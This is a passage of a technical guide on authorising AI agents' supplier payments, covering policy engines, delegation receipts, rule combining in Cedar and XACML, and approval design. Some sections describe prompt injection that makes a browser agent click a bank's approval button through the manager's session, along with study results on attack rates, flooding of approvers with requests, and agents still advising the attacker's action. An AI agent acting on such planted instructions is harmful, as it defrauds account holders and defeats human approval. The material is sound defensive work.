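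The second concerns what the approval covers, which by default is the subject, the resource, the action and any context fields that the engine has marked as relevant. If the bank put the amount in an unmarked context field, an approval for €4,000 could also match a request for €40,000. The request above avoids this because the amount, the payee's account and the invoice are among the action's properties.

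Third, an approval can be reused. McGuinness expects that an approval will typically cover a class of future requests, so that agents making many requests don't have to ask each time. Even a narrow approval would match a second attempt to pay the same invoice before the approval expires. The manufacturer's engine therefore has to mark each approval as used and refuse it the next time.

A policy engine also concentrates power in its administrators, because anyone who can edit its rules can release a payment without being on the list of approvers. The engine is also useful only if the bank consults it. Logius' *NLgov Profile for OpenID AuthZEN Authorization API 1.0.0* adapts an earlier draft of the API for the Dutch government. This is one early sign of uptake, but it doesn't show that a commercial bank will call a customer's engine before every transfer.

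### The service that performs the action

The bank's payment service receives the actual order, and every payment from the account must pass through it. Schrock ranks deployments by where they check the approval, and places those that check it at the payment service highest.

| Class | Where the check happens | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Verified execution | In the service that performs the action | Whoever controls the service can still bypass the check |
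| Gated middleware | In a layer between the agent and the credential that pays | Whoever controls that layer's code can bypass it |
| Evidence only | Nowhere before the payment | The receipts serve audits and stop nothing |

Schrock requires a deployment to declare its class in its receipts and not to advertise a stronger one. The protocol's reference software doesn't record the class yet, so a customer has to ask for it.

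The bank is well placed to stop a payment but not to apply the manager rule. It doesn't know who entered the supplier's details, and it would need a copy of the rule that is updated whenever the company changes the original. If the manufacturer has accounts at two banks, neither bank can calculate the day's total for a supplier. The bank should therefore enforce the decision from the company's engine instead of making its own.

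If the bank won't consult the engine, the manufacturer can run a payment gateway, a program that holds the only credentials agents can pay with. The agent sends its payment orders to the gateway, which forwards only those the engine permits. This arrangement falls into Schrock's middle class. The manufacturer should run the gateway itself, because a vendor that controlled the code could bypass the check on its own agent. The agent must also have no other way into the account, such as the clerk's online banking session.

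### Checking the company's record at the moment of payment

A judgement can become outdated before the payment goes through. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) proposes checking a company's authority record at the moment of payment. All five authors are executives of ChainIT, which sells identity and payment software, and they describe their own product's design.

1. The company keeps a versioned record of who may act, for what purpose, within what limits and with which separate approvers.
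2. Somebody with authority under that record grants the agent a narrower authority. Within its limits, the agent works without asking anyone.
3. A new payee, a changed account or a larger amount can take a payment outside those limits. A person with independent authority must then approve that exact payment, with a biometric check.
4. The system reserves the amount against the company's limits and issues a credential that works once, for one payment.
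5. The component that connects to the payment network tests ten conditions and uses up the credential as it pays.

All ten conditions must hold.

| Question | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Does the agent have authority? | It has authenticated itself, and the company's record supports the authority it claims |
| May it use that authority now? | The evidence is acceptable, the compliance decision permits the payment, the company's workflow returns "Allow" and the status information is recent enough |
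| Is this the right payment? | The system has reserved the amount, the required people have approved, the digest matches and nobody has used the credential |

The agent can propose payments with its ordinary session credential, but the payment component must reject that credential as authority to pay. The reservation in step 4 also prevents simultaneous requests, such as the four payments of €9,500, from using the same allowance.

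In Blackburn and colleagues' design, the record permanently shows that the company gave the agent authority, but the payment component looks up whether that authority still holds. The design allows cached status information for lower-risk payments, so how soon a withdrawal of authority takes effect depends on how old that information is. The manufacturer would want a live check for anything above €10,000.

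In this design, the company still sets the rule and is responsible for how its workflow combines the results. But ChainIT would supply the record, the rules engine and the credential, and in some deployments the payment platform too. A fault or break-in at ChainIT could therefore affect several of these functions at once. The paper explains the design through an illustrative scenario, so it makes a better case for checking authority at the last moment than for this particular product.

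### Three situations

The right judge depends on whose money is at stake and who made the rule.

| Candidate | An employee spends the employer's money | The user owns the account | A law binds the service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorisation server | Can judge if it applies the employer's rule to each payment | Can collect the owner's consent directly | Can require the login that the law demands |
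| User's signed receipt | Can block, but can't waive the employer's rule | Well suited to the owner's own limits | Can't waive the service's duty |
| Organisation's policy engine | Best judge | Suitable only if the owner controls it | Can add conditions but not remove the legal ones |
| Service that acts | Should enforce the employer's answer | Should enforce the owner's limits | Must judge its own duty and refuse if necessary |

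As the clerk's employer, the manufacturer can withdraw the clerk's authority, but the clerk's receipt will still pass its signature check. Nelson acknowledges that a company can suspend an employee's account without invalidating an earlier receipt. Only the user who signed a receipt, the operator, and any platform-level authority named in the operator's configuration can revoke it. The manufacturer is neither the user nor the operator, so it should have the vendor name it as the platform-level authority before the agent starts work.

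The company's login system can also trigger a revocation by sending an event when it ends the clerk's session or when the clerk's credentials change. Nelson recommends that revocations reach all active verifiers within 60 seconds. The bank should still consult the company's engine for large payments, because €40,000 can leave the account in less than a minute.

Suppose the same vendor's agent pays household bills from a personal account. The account holder makes the rule and may change it at any time. The delegation receipt is more useful here because there is no employer's rule that it might leave out, and the vendor is the party most likely to exceed the holder's wishes. If the vendor also ran the policy engine, it would be judging its own agent. The holder could instead use a server that represents the user, as in the protocol by Hardt. A limit such as "ask me above €500" then protects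 the holder from the agent's mistakes but not from their own, because the holder both sets the rule and gives the approval.

The service may also have a legal duty that the company cannot waive. If EU law requires the bank to authenticate the payer and no exemption applies, the bank must refuse an unauthenticated payment even when the manager has approved it and the engine has returned "true".

The bank may also hold evidence that it can't share. In the United States, for example, a bank that reports a suspicious transaction to the authorities is not allowed to reveal that the report exists. Blackburn and colleagues suggest giving the other parties only a result such as "Hold: manual review required". The company's engine can't evaluate a duty that depends on evidence it isn't allowed to access, so the bank has to do so itself. The payment service has to receive both the bank's decision and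 the engine's, and it needs a rule for combining them when they differ.

### Assigning the powers

A company can assign the four powers as follows.

1. List every rule that applies to the action and who made it. For the supplier payment, these include the company's approval rule, the clerk's delegation and the bank's legal duties. Assign the powers separately for each.
2. Name the person or body that may set each rule, and check that they have authority over the money or the duty concerned.
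3. Trace every route by which the action can happen, including standing orders, older tokens and the clerk's own login. Give the power to stop it to a component that all these routes pass through.
4. Choose a judge that can read every fact the rule mentions and that answers to whoever set the rule. Exclude the agent and its vendor.
5. List the evidence and who can create or edit each item. Nobody who requests a payment should be able to edit the records that determine whether it goes through.
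6. Write down who may change the rule and who may waive it for a single action.
7. Have the judge refuse a test payment, attempt that payment by every route from step 3, and confirm that no money moves.

For two of the rules that apply to the €40,000 payment, the record might look like this.

| Entry | Company's approval rule | Bank's duty to authenticate the payer |
|---|---|---|
| Who set it | Finance director | EU legislators |
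| Who judges a payment | Company's policy engine | The bank |
| Evidence | Managers' approvals and refusals, supplier list, payment ledger | The payer's login and a code specific to the amount and payee |
| What stops the payment | Bank's payment service | Bank's payment service |
| Who may change it | Finance director and another director, together | EU legislators |
| Who may waive it for one payment | Two directors who did not request the payment | Nobody, though the bank may use a legal exemption |
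| What to log | Old and new text or the waived payment, the reason, both names and the time | The result of the authentication, or the exemption used |

Changing the rule should take at least as many approvers as releasing the largest payment the change would allow. Otherwise, a finance director who isn't allowed to release €250,000 alone could raise the threshold to €300,000, release the payment and lower the threshold again.

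A waiver should apply to one payment and expire quickly. The log should record it as a waiver, because an auditor who saw it listed as an approval would conclude that the payment had met the ordinary rule. If the directors keep waiving the rule for the same kind of payment, they should change the rule.

Changing the policy also means that a company must ask again for every approval the bank has not yet used, because each signature in Schrock's protocol covers one exact version of the policy. This applies even if the change is unrelated to those payments. The company can avoid most of these repeat requests by making changes when few payments are pending.

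## Resolving conflicting answers from the layers

The token check, the delegation receipt and the company's policy engine may each give a different answer for the same €40,000 payment. Each answer can be correct under its own rule, but the bank's payment service must either pay or not pay. The company and the bank should therefore agree on a rule for combining the answers before a conflict arises.

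### Three outcomes in order of strictness

Each layer can return one of three outcomes:

- **Permit (0):** the layer has no objection to the payment.
- **Ask (1):** the payment needs an approval that it doesn't have yet.
- **Refuse (2):** the payment must not go ahead, even if a manager approves it.

Let *t*, *r* and *p* be the outcomes from the token, the receipt and the company's policy. The combined outcome is the strictest of them:

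outcome = max(*t*, *r*, *p*)

If the token and the receipt permit the payment and the policy returns "ask", the result is max(0, 0, 1) = 1, so the bank waits for an approval. If the receipt prohibits the payment, the result is 2, whatever the other layers return. Adding another layer can make the result stricter but never looser. The order of the answers doesn't affect the result.

An approval changes one layer's answer before the bank combines the answers. When a finance manager approves the payment, the policy engine's answer goes from 1 ("ask") to 0. An approval never changes a 2 ("refuse"). Suppose the company has blocked a supplier because of suspected fraud. If the engine returned "ask" for that supplier, any finance manager could release the money, so it should return "refuse". The policy's author has to choose between "ask" and "refuse" for every rule.

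Two layers may also have different requirements. For example, the company's engine may require a finance manager's approval while the bank requires the payer to authenticate. The bank should keep a list of unmet requirements and wait until all are met. One person's response can meet two requirements only if that person is eligible under both.

If a required layer doesn't respond, the bank must not pay. A missing response differs from a refusal because the same request may succeed once the layer is working again.

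### Combining rules in XACML and Cedar

XACML, an access-control language from the standards body OASIS, offers several rules for combining policy results. Each result can be Permit, Deny, NotApplicable if no rule matches the request, or Indeterminate if an error prevents a decision. Cedar, a policy language that Amazon Web Services (AWS) developed, has one fixed rule. Any matching "forbid" policy overrides every "permit" policy, and Cedar denies the request if no "permit" policy matches.

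The table applies these rules to three situations. In the first two, the token and the receipt permit the payment.

| Combining rule | Company policy forbids it | Company policy fails with an error | No rule matches in any layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deny-overrides | Deny | Indeterminate | NotApplicable |
| Permit-overrides | Permit | Permit | NotApplicable |
| First-applicable, with the token rule first | Permit | Permit | NotApplicable |
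| Deny-unless-permit | Permit | Permit | Deny |
| Permit-unless-deny | Deny | Permit | Permit |
| Cedar, with the company policy as a "forbid" | Deny | Allow | Deny |

Deny-overrides is the only rule here that blocks the payment in all three situations, provided the bank pays only on Permit. Deny-unless-permit is less cautious than it sounds, because a valid token is enough to satisfy it. With first-applicable, the result depends on the order of the rules.

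The looser rules are useful within a layer. For example, permit-overrides works well when either a finance manager or a director may approve a payment. The company can use these rules inside its own engine and still take the strictest answer across layers.

XACML's deny-overrides also handles errors differently depending on what the failed rule could have decided. If the rule could only have permitted the payment and another rule permits it, the result is Permit. If the failed rule could have denied it, the result is Indeterminate. An older version for combining policies, which OASIS still documents, returns Deny after any error, so two products that offer "deny-overrides" can give different answers.

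Cedar ignores a policy that fails with an error. Cedar's documentation explains that otherwise, an application that worked well with 100 policies might refuse every request because of a mistake in the 101st. However, ignoring a failed policy can be dangerous when that policy is an approval rule. The following policies are meant to require approval for amounts above €10,000.

```cedar
permit (principal, action == Action::"pay_supplier", resource);

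forbid (principal, action == Action::"pay_supplier", resource)
when { context.amount_cents > 1000000 }
unless { context.approvals >= 1 };
```

If the request for €40,000 has no "approvals" field, the "forbid" policy fails with an error. Cedar skips it, and the "permit" policy lets the payment through. The cloud-computing blog One Cloud Please shows how to prevent this by testing for the field first:

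```cedar
unless { context has "approvals" && context.approvals >= 1 };
```

A missing amount would cause the same failure, so the application should reject any request without one. It can also treat an "Allow" as a refusal if the response lists errors. AWS has proved that "forbid" overrides "permit" and that the order of policies doesn't matter, but neither property helps if Cedar skips the "forbid" policy. In the version 4.11.0 source code, skipping is still Cedar's only way of handling errors.

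*Understanding Cedar policies*, part of AWS's guide to its agent platform, explains that a condition can read the OAuth token and the parameters of an agent's tool call, so a rule can test the amount the agent is trying to pay. The number of approvals still has to come from the company's records, because the agent writes the tool parameters.

Neither language has an "ask" outcome, but a company can get one by evaluating the request twice. The first evaluation uses the approvals that exist. If the payment fails that evaluation, the second assumes that two eligible managers have approved it. If the payment would then pass, the outcome is "ask"; otherwise it is "refuse". The software must never release money because of the second evaluation. McGuinness's approval profile can then convey the outcome to the bank. A denial with an "access_request" object means "ask", and the bank must treat a denial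 without that object as final, whatever else the reply contains.

### When any layer can block urgent work

Taking the strictest answer makes the system less available, because every layer has to work for a payment to go out. Suppose four layers each work 99.5% of the time and fail independently. All four will be working at the same time about 98% of the time (0.995⁴). In a 30-day month, payments would be blocked for about 14 hours, compared with under four hours for a single layer.

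A layer can also block a payment while working as designed. For example, an electricity supplier may threaten to cut off a factory at midnight, but the factory's agent can't pay because the agent's vendor corrected a spelling mistake in its instructions that afternoon. Each layer therefore needs someone who can deal with a block and whom staff can reach outside office hours.

That person should change only their own layer's answer. At the manufacturer, two directors may waive the approval rule for one payment, which changes the policy engine's answer to "permit". The directors can't repair the clerk's receipt, so the clerk has to sign a new one. If the clerk is unavailable, an authorised employee can make the payment by hand with the usual approvals. A general override for all layers would be quicker, but anyone who obtained it could ignore every rule.

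In McGuinness's profile, an access request can carry an "emergency" flag to seek a faster route with additional auditing. The manufacturer could use it to alert several managers at once. The flag should not reduce the number of approvers, because a manipulated agent could mark every payment as urgent.

### Common conflicts

| Situation | Token | Receipt | Policy | Outcome | What can change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
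| Valid token, but no manager has approved | Permit | Permit | Ask | Ask | A finance manager's approval |
| Manager approved, but the token only covers reading invoices | Refuse | Permit | Permit | Refuse | A token that covers the payment |
| Receipt covers the payment, but the company has blocked the supplier | Permit | Permit | Refuse | Refuse | The company unblocks the supplier |
| Manager approved, but the clerk's receipt prohibits the payment | Permit | Refuse | Permit | Refuse | A new receipt from the clerk |
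| Manager approved, and then somebody revoked the clerk's receipt | Permit | Refuse | Permit | Refuse | A new receipt from the clerk |
| Manager approved, and then the company changed its policy | Permit | Permit | Ask, if the new version requires approval | Ask | An approval under the new version |

When the token is too narrow, the agent should request a suitable one from the authorisation server without asking the manager again. The approval remains valid if the payment is unchanged and the 24 hours haven't passed, but the authorisation server may still refuse wider access.

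A manager's approval doesn't override a clerk's receipt, even though the manager is more senior. The approval meets the company's rule, but the receipt still limits what the clerk has delegated to the agent. The manager can either ask the clerk to sign a new receipt or have an employee make the payment. If the approval could override the receipt, a manipulated agent could escape the clerk's prohibitions by persuading one hurried manager.

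Nelson's pseudocode can give the agent a misleading reason for such a refusal because it checks the allowlist before the list of denied actions. The clerk's receipt prohibits changes to supplier details, which are also missing from the allowlist, so the verifier returns "ACTION_NOT_IN_SCOPE" instead of "ACTION_EXPLICITLY_DENIED". After a scope failure, the agent may ask for a micro-receipt, so it could prompt the clerk to allow what the clerk prohibited. The manufacturer should have the verifier check the prohibitions first.

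Under Nelson's protocol, actions taken before the log's revocation timestamp remain valid, and later ones must fail. An action already in progress may finish only if, like reading a file, it is harmless to repeat and destroys nothing. The system must abort any other action in progress, including a payment. A bank may be unable to recall money it has already sent, so the company and the bank should agree on the last step at which a revocation still stops a transfer.

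### When the policy changes after a manager signs

Suppose a manager approves the €40,000 payment at 10:00. At 10:30 the finance director lowers the threshold for two approvers from €100,000 to €30,000, and at 10:45 the bank prepares to pay. Two managers must now approve it. In Schrock's protocol, the first manager must also sign again because the policy's hash has changed.

If the director had instead raised the first threshold from €10,000 to €50,000, the payment would need no approval. The old signature would still fail verification, so the bank should first check with the policy engine whether the payment needs approval, and verify a signature only if it does. Otherwise, loosening the policy would block a payment that the stricter policy allowed.

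McGuinness's profile is more flexible because it doesn't tie an approval to one version of the policy. An approval can therefore survive an unrelated change, such as a new rule about travel expenses, which saves managers some repeat requests. However, the company has to rely on its engine to identify which changes matter. The decision point must also check whether anyone has revoked, cancelled or replaced the approval, even if it hasn't expired. If the company uses both formats, the signed policy hash will still require managers to sign again, even after an unrelated change.

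A later policy change doesn't make an earlier payment improper. If the bank had paid at 10:15, one approval would have been enough. Schrock separates this historical acceptance from acceptance under current policy, and forbids using historical acceptance alone to authorise a new action. Auditors therefore need the policy version that applied when the bank paid.

### Two conflicts in the Delegation Receipt Protocol

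Nelson's verifier can return a permit with the field "reauthRequired" set to true. Depending on the receipt's settings, this can happen when:

- the receipt expires in less than 300 seconds
- the session's trust score is below 50
- the clerk's roles or permissions have changed since signing

The software that receives this answer should start obtaining a new authorisation, but it "MUST NOT block execution on that basis alone", so the receipt's answer counts as "permit" under the combining rule. A €4,000 payment to a known supplier can go ahead while the clerk renews the receipt. If a €40,000 payment has to wait, that is only because the company's policy requires a manager's approval. The log should record that reason, since a developer who saw only the field might conclude that the bank had broken the protocol.

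A company rule that refused every payment with "reauthRequired" would conflict with the draft. The company can instead require the underlying fact, for example that the clerk currently works in accounts. If the clerk has moved to marketing, the policy engine refuses the payment under that rule, independently of "reauthRequired".

The code "PROVIDER_UPDATE_DETECTED" is easy to confuse with this field because both require a new authorisation. But the code is a denial, so the agent has to stop until the user accepts the change to the underlying model.

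The other conflict arises when someone tries to make the agent more careful. Suppose the finance director asks the vendor to add "Ask a manager before paying more than €10,000" to the agent's instructions. The addition changes the instructions' hash, so every receipt signed for the old text fails with "OPERATOR_INSTRUCTIONS_MISMATCH". If 200 users have signed receipts for the same instructions, the vendor needs a new signature from each of them.

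The hash shows that the text changed but not whether the change made the agent stricter. Nelson requires the agent to report the mismatch to the user, since it could mean a vendor has departed from what the user agreed to. Adding a tool for requesting approvals can cause a similar failure, because a receipt may also include a hash of the agent's tool descriptions.

The approval rule therefore belongs in the company's policy engine, where the finance director can change it without affecting any receipt. This is also safer because a language model may fail to follow its instructions. The instructions can include a general sentence, such as "If a payment is awaiting approval, wait for the result", if the vendor adds it before users sign. They should not include amounts or approvers' names.

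### Authority that arises after approval

An approved action can give an agent new powers. Suppose a manager approves €300 for a service that supplies exchange rates, and the provider returns a credential that can also move money between accounts. The price, the provider and the order all match the approval, but the manager never agreed to letting the agent transfer money.

Zhu and Wang prove that a system can't reliably catch this by examining only the transaction, because two identical purchase records can lead to credentials with different powers. They propose treating the use of a returned credential as a separate decision. For the exchange-rate service, the process would be as follows.

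1. The manager approves the purchase, and the company's system reserves the money and places the order.
2. A broker, a program outside the agent's control, receives the credential and holds it.
3. Other software finds out from the provider what the credential can actually do.
4. The decision point evaluates these powers against current policy. If it can't establish them, the credential stays with the broker.
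5. If the decision point permits the use, the agent receives a reference that works only through the broker.
6. The broker checks each later use of the credential.

In the example, the decision point could reject the credential or ask a manager to approve its wider powers. The company could also ask the provider for a credential that only allows reading exchange rates.

Spending limits don't solve the problem. In one of Zhu and Wang's examples, an agent uses four aliases to obtain four free workers when it is allowed only one. In another, a refund returns the money, but the credential still works. The company should therefore count credentials as well as money spent, and cancel a credential when it cancels the purchase.

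In a test of a version that connected tool calls to Docker, which runs programs in isolated containers, both legitimate cases finished, and none of the 16 unsafe ones led to an unauthorised request to start a container. The proofs assume that every returned credential passes through the broker. If the provider instead emails the key to an inbox that the agent can read, the agent can use it without any of these checks.

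### What to tell the agent

An agent that receives only "no" may give up on a payment that needs a few more minutes, or keep retrying one that the company has prohibited. Four messages cover the main cases.

| Message | Meaning | Can the agent try again? |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | At least one layer rules out the payment | Only after somebody has changed what caused the refusal, such as a token that was too narrow |
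| Awaiting approval | The payment can go ahead if the right people approve it | It should check the status and not send a second order |
| Expired | A request, approval or receipt has run out of time | Yes, with a new request and a new receipt or approval if needed |
| Temporarily unavailable | A layer couldn't give an answer | Yes, with the same request after a delay, up to a set limit |

The bank has to translate each format's results into these messages.

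| Format | Result | Message to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Approval task (McGuinness) | "pending" | Awaiting approval |
| | "denied" or "cancelled" | Refused |
| | "expired" | Expired |
| | "failed" | Temporarily unavailable, but a retry needs a new task |
| Delegation receipt (Nelson) | "RECEIPT_REVOKED" or "ACTION_EXPLICITLY_DENIED" | Refused |
| | "RECEIPT_EXPIRED" | Expired |
| Approval receipt (Schrock) | "REFUSE", because the amount or account differs | Refused |
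| | "REFUSE", only because the policy has changed | Awaiting approval, if the new policy requires one |
| | "INDETERMINATE" | Temporarily unavailable |

McGuinness also allows services to define further statuses, and the bank must treat any it doesn't know as not approved.

Nelson's list of codes has none for an unreachable revocation log. The draft treats an unknown revocation status as a revocation. This correctly blocks the payment, but a developer might then return "RECEIPT_REVOKED", and the agent would abandon the invoice because of a brief outage. The manufacturer should add a separate code. It should also shorten the one-hour default limit on cached revocation data, because a receipt could otherwise keep working for most of an hour after the clerk revokes it.

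While a payment awaits approval, the component tracking the task can follow McGuinness's polling advice. It first waits several seconds between checks, then gradually lengthens the interval to at most a minute, with some random variation. If the service specifies a longer wait, the component must wait that long. Each approval request should also carry an idempotency key, which identifies repeated submissions as the same request. If a connection fails and the software resubmits the request, the approval service can return the existing task instead of prompting the manager twice. If the amount has changed but the key hasn't, the service must reject the request.

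If the connection fails after the bank has received the order, the agent should first look up the payment by its identifier.

The messages should reveal only what the recipient needs to know. McGuinness recommends separating the reasons shown to users from the diagnostic details for administrators. An agent needs to know that a payment requires approval, but not that the threshold is €10,000.

### Tests for each case

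The manufacturer and the bank can run these tests in a test account, with the sums and thresholds scaled down. The amounts below are from the real policy.

| Test | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Order €40,000 with a valid token and receipt but no approval | Awaiting approval |
| Add the approval, but use a token that only reads invoices | Refused. With a suitable token, the bank pays without a second prompt to the manager |
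| Order a payment to a blocked supplier with two managers' approvals | Refused |
| Have a manager approve a payment that the clerk's receipt prohibits | Refused, with no request for a micro-receipt |
| Revoke the clerk's receipt after the approval and before the payment | Refused |
| Tighten the policy after the approval | Awaiting approval under the new version |
| Loosen the policy so that the payment needs no approval | The bank pays |
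| Let an approval request lapse | Expired. A new request starts a new evaluation |
| Disconnect the policy engine | Temporarily unavailable. After reconnection, the bank pays once |
| Order €4,000 and then €40,000 from different suppliers, both with "reauthRequired" | The bank pays the first. The second is awaiting approval |
| Change the threshold in the policy engine | Existing delegation receipts still pass verification |
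| Approve a purchase that returns an overly powerful credential | The agent can't use the credential |
| Break the connection just after the bank pays | The agent finds the completed payment and doesn't order another |

Schrock requires anyone who claims to support the approval bundle to publish and pass a similar set of hostile tests. The tests include an approval presented for a different action and a timeout that must not lead to a payment or a blind retry.

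The combining rule has few enough cases to test them all. Three layers with three possible answers each give 27 combinations. The rule should permit the payment in one of them, require approval in seven and refuse the payment in 19. The answers can arrive in six orders, so 162 automated runs cover every case.

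## Making sure a person gave the approval

The combining rule treats a manager's approval as a fact the bank can look up. In practice, the bank receives a click, a token or a signature, which an agent can sometimes produce without the manager.

### How an agent can press the approval button

Some agents operate a web browser in which their user is already signed in. Suppose a finance manager who is signed in to the bank asks such an agent to summarise a supplier's web page, and an attacker has planted instructions on that page.

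1. When the manager signed in, the bank stored a cookie in the browser that identifies the session as the manager's.
2. The agent reads the supplier's page and follows a link to a consent screen on the bank's site.
3. The agent presses the approval button.
4. The browser sends the cookie with the request, just as it would if the manager had clicked.
5. The bank checks the cookie and records that the manager approved.

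The record is wrong, but nothing in it looks unusual. The standard defence against forged requests from other websites doesn't help, because the agent submits the bank's own form. Computer scientists call such a program a confused deputy. It holds authority from one party, here the manager, and lets another party choose how to use it.

### The browser-agent study

Hossen (2026), in *The Agent Clicks Approve*, measured how often this happens on a test server. The agents used an open-source browser framework with one of two models, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.5. They had two kinds of task:

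- In the consent task, the user asked only for a summary of a page. Hossen recorded whether the agent approved an outside application's access to the user's account.
- In the webhook task, the user asked the agent to finish some setup work. Hossen recorded whether the agent registered an address of the attacker's choosing to receive the account's billing events.

The defence that worked was a check at the service. Before the agent starts, the service receives a list of what the user's task authorises, such as one named application's access to one named account. It refuses any request that isn't on the list. Hossen compared this check with an instruction telling the model that only the user's task could authorise an approval.

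| Condition | Runs in which the action completed |
|---|---|
| Attack, no defence | 73 of 73 |
| Attack, policy stated to Claude Haiku 4.5 (consent task only) | 7 of 10 |
| Attack, check at the service | 0 of 70 |
| Same task, harmless page | 0 of 92 |
| Task that named the action, check at the service | 73 of 73 |

Even with the check in place, the agents sent the unauthorised request in all 70 runs, often more than once, and the service refused it every time. The last row of the table also matters, because a service that refused everything would have stopped every attack too.

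In another control, the user's task named one account, but the consent screen showed a different one. Claude Haiku 4.5 tried to approve the wrong account in all five runs, and the service refused each attempt. GPT-5.5 noticed the difference in all eight of its runs and approved nothing.

The instruction to the model appeared to work much better in an easier test, where labels on the pages showed which party was untrusted. Only 1 of 10 attacks completed. A company that tests its agent on such pages could overestimate how well an instruction protects it.

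The attacker also kept some influence after the service blocked the request. In 49 of the 53 consent runs that the service blocked, the agent's final report listed approving the request as a next step. A user who followed that advice would approve the request with a genuine click, which the agent couldn't supply. The service should show the user directly what it blocked, so the user doesn't have to rely on the agent's summary.

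The study has several limits. Hossen's server had no login step and never asked the user to authenticate again. It received the list of authorised actions directly, but a real service would have to recognise the agent's session and get the list through a channel the agent can't write to. The software that derived some of the lists recognised only two prepared forms of task. Each combination of model, task and defence had at most ten runs, and each task had one planted text.

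How often such attacks succeed also depends on the model. An older OpenAI model approved the request in 4 of 10 runs on a different version of the pages. Newer models can be much more resistant. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports tests by an outside company in which an average of 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without extra safeguards, compared with 19.03% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic commissioned the tests. They used different attacks from Hossen's, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable. With a check at the service, the bank doesn't need to know which model its customer's agent uses.

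### Keeping the approval out of the agent's reach

Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, propose a two-part test. An approval protects an action only if someone who has taken over the agent can't produce the approval, and the approval covers exactly the action taken. The test leads to four requirements for the manufacturer.

| Requirement | A setup that fails it | What it doesn't prove |
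|---|---|---|
| A separate channel for the request | The approval page is open in a browser that the agent operates | Who was holding the phone |
| A key or device that the agent can't use | The manager's key works on the agent's computer without a fingerprint or PIN | That the manager read the request |
| A display built from the exact action | The agent writes the text on the approval screen | That the manager understood it, or that the invoice is genuine |
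| A check where the action completes | Only the agent's own software checks the approval | That a person gave the approval |

A CIBA prompt on the manager's phone provides a separate channel, unless the agent can also open a web version of the approval app. An emailed one-time code doesn't provide a separate channel if the agent can read the mailbox. Even if only the manager receives the code, it isn't tied to a particular payment, so someone could use it to approve a different one.

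A passkey is a signing key that a person unlocks on their own device. It is stronger evidence than a code, but, as with an approval receipt, the signature doesn't prove what the screen displayed. The company should register every manager's key before the agent starts work, because a manipulated agent might be able to register its own key under the name of a manager who doesn't have one yet.

Kodathala and colleagues built a gateway that meets all four requirements. It runs on a separate computer, stores the agent's request, builds the approval screen from the stored copy and executes only that copy. In their experiments, asking for approval on a second device had no measurable benefit over using a trusted display on the agent's own computer. A second device still matters if an attacker controls the agent's entire computer. The approvers were simulations and language models, so the experiments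 did not test how carefully people read approval requests.

A developer can't assume that an agent framework's built-in approval function meets these requirements. Kodathala and colleagues examined ten frameworks and similar tools and found that none produces an approval record an outsider could verify. In eight cases they could test whether the action could change after the approval, and in four of those it could.

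### How carefully people answer

Even when the right person answers on the right device, they may answer by reflex, as South warned in 2025. The white paper's example is an advertising agent that turns one instruction into hundreds of separate changes within seconds. Later studies have measured how people respond.

Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave 93%. A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, since most requests are harmless. Researchers have to plant harmful requests to find out whether people notice them.

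| Study | Participants | How common risky requests were | Risky requests approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues, plain prompt | 20 volunteers | Half of all requests | 55.0% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 34 people outside the software industry | 7 of 18 | 40.3% |
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | One per session | 86.4% |
| scalex.dev | Players in over 40,000 rounds of a game | About a third | About a third |

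Anthropic replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Testers caught about 17% of these commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated reviewer caught 89% of the same commands. Anthropic published these figures to support making that reviewer the default, so it has an interest in the result. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

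The claim that people miss about a third of threats matches the result of a browser game described in scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*. Players approved or denied an agent's commands against the clock. The developer notes that the game wasn't an academic study and that threats were far more common in it than in ordinary work, so the figure shouldn't serve as an estimate of how often finance managers miss threats.

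*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) uses "risky" in a milder sense, for actions that go beyond the agent's task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Some participants may have wanted the pass.

These studies measured different things, so their percentages can't be compared directly. But the worst result came from the study with the rarest threats, and fraudulent invoices are even rarer. The manufacturer shouldn't assume that its managers will do as well as people who expect half of all requests to be threats.

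The design of the request also affects the result. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) gave four groups of 20 people the same kinds of request with different amounts of information.

| What the screen displayed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
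| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Organising it around the consequence may have helped further, but the study was too small to rule out that it had no effect. For the manufacturer's split payments, the screen could show the supplier's total for the day first.

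Poor prompts also appear in reports of actual damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt didn't make the command's effect clear.

An agent can also wear people down by sending many approval requests. Kodathala and colleagues could test this in seven frameworks, and none of them limited the number of requests within a run. The manufacturer's approval service should merge duplicates, cap the number of open requests and suspend an agent after repeated refusals. These measures reduce the problem but don't solve it, since even with such limits in the gateway, between 45% and 60% of flooding attempts succeeded against a simulated approver.

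### What the managers' workload looks like

Suppose the manufacturer's agents make 2,000 payments a day, 4% of them need one manager's approval, and each approval takes two minutes. The 80 daily requests would take 160 minutes, or 32 minutes for each of five managers. If eight of those payments exceed €100,000 and need a second manager's approval, the total would rise to 176 minutes.

The average number of requests per day doesn't show how many arrive on the busiest days. The policy passes a request to someone else after four hours, and one manager working without a break can answer 120 requests in that time. If 240 requests arrive on the last morning of the month, two managers can do nothing else until the afternoon.

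The company can change the workload in several ways, and each one also changes the risk. The table starts from the 80 requests and leaves out second approvals.

| Change | Requests a day | Managers' time | Effect on risk |
|---|---|---|---|
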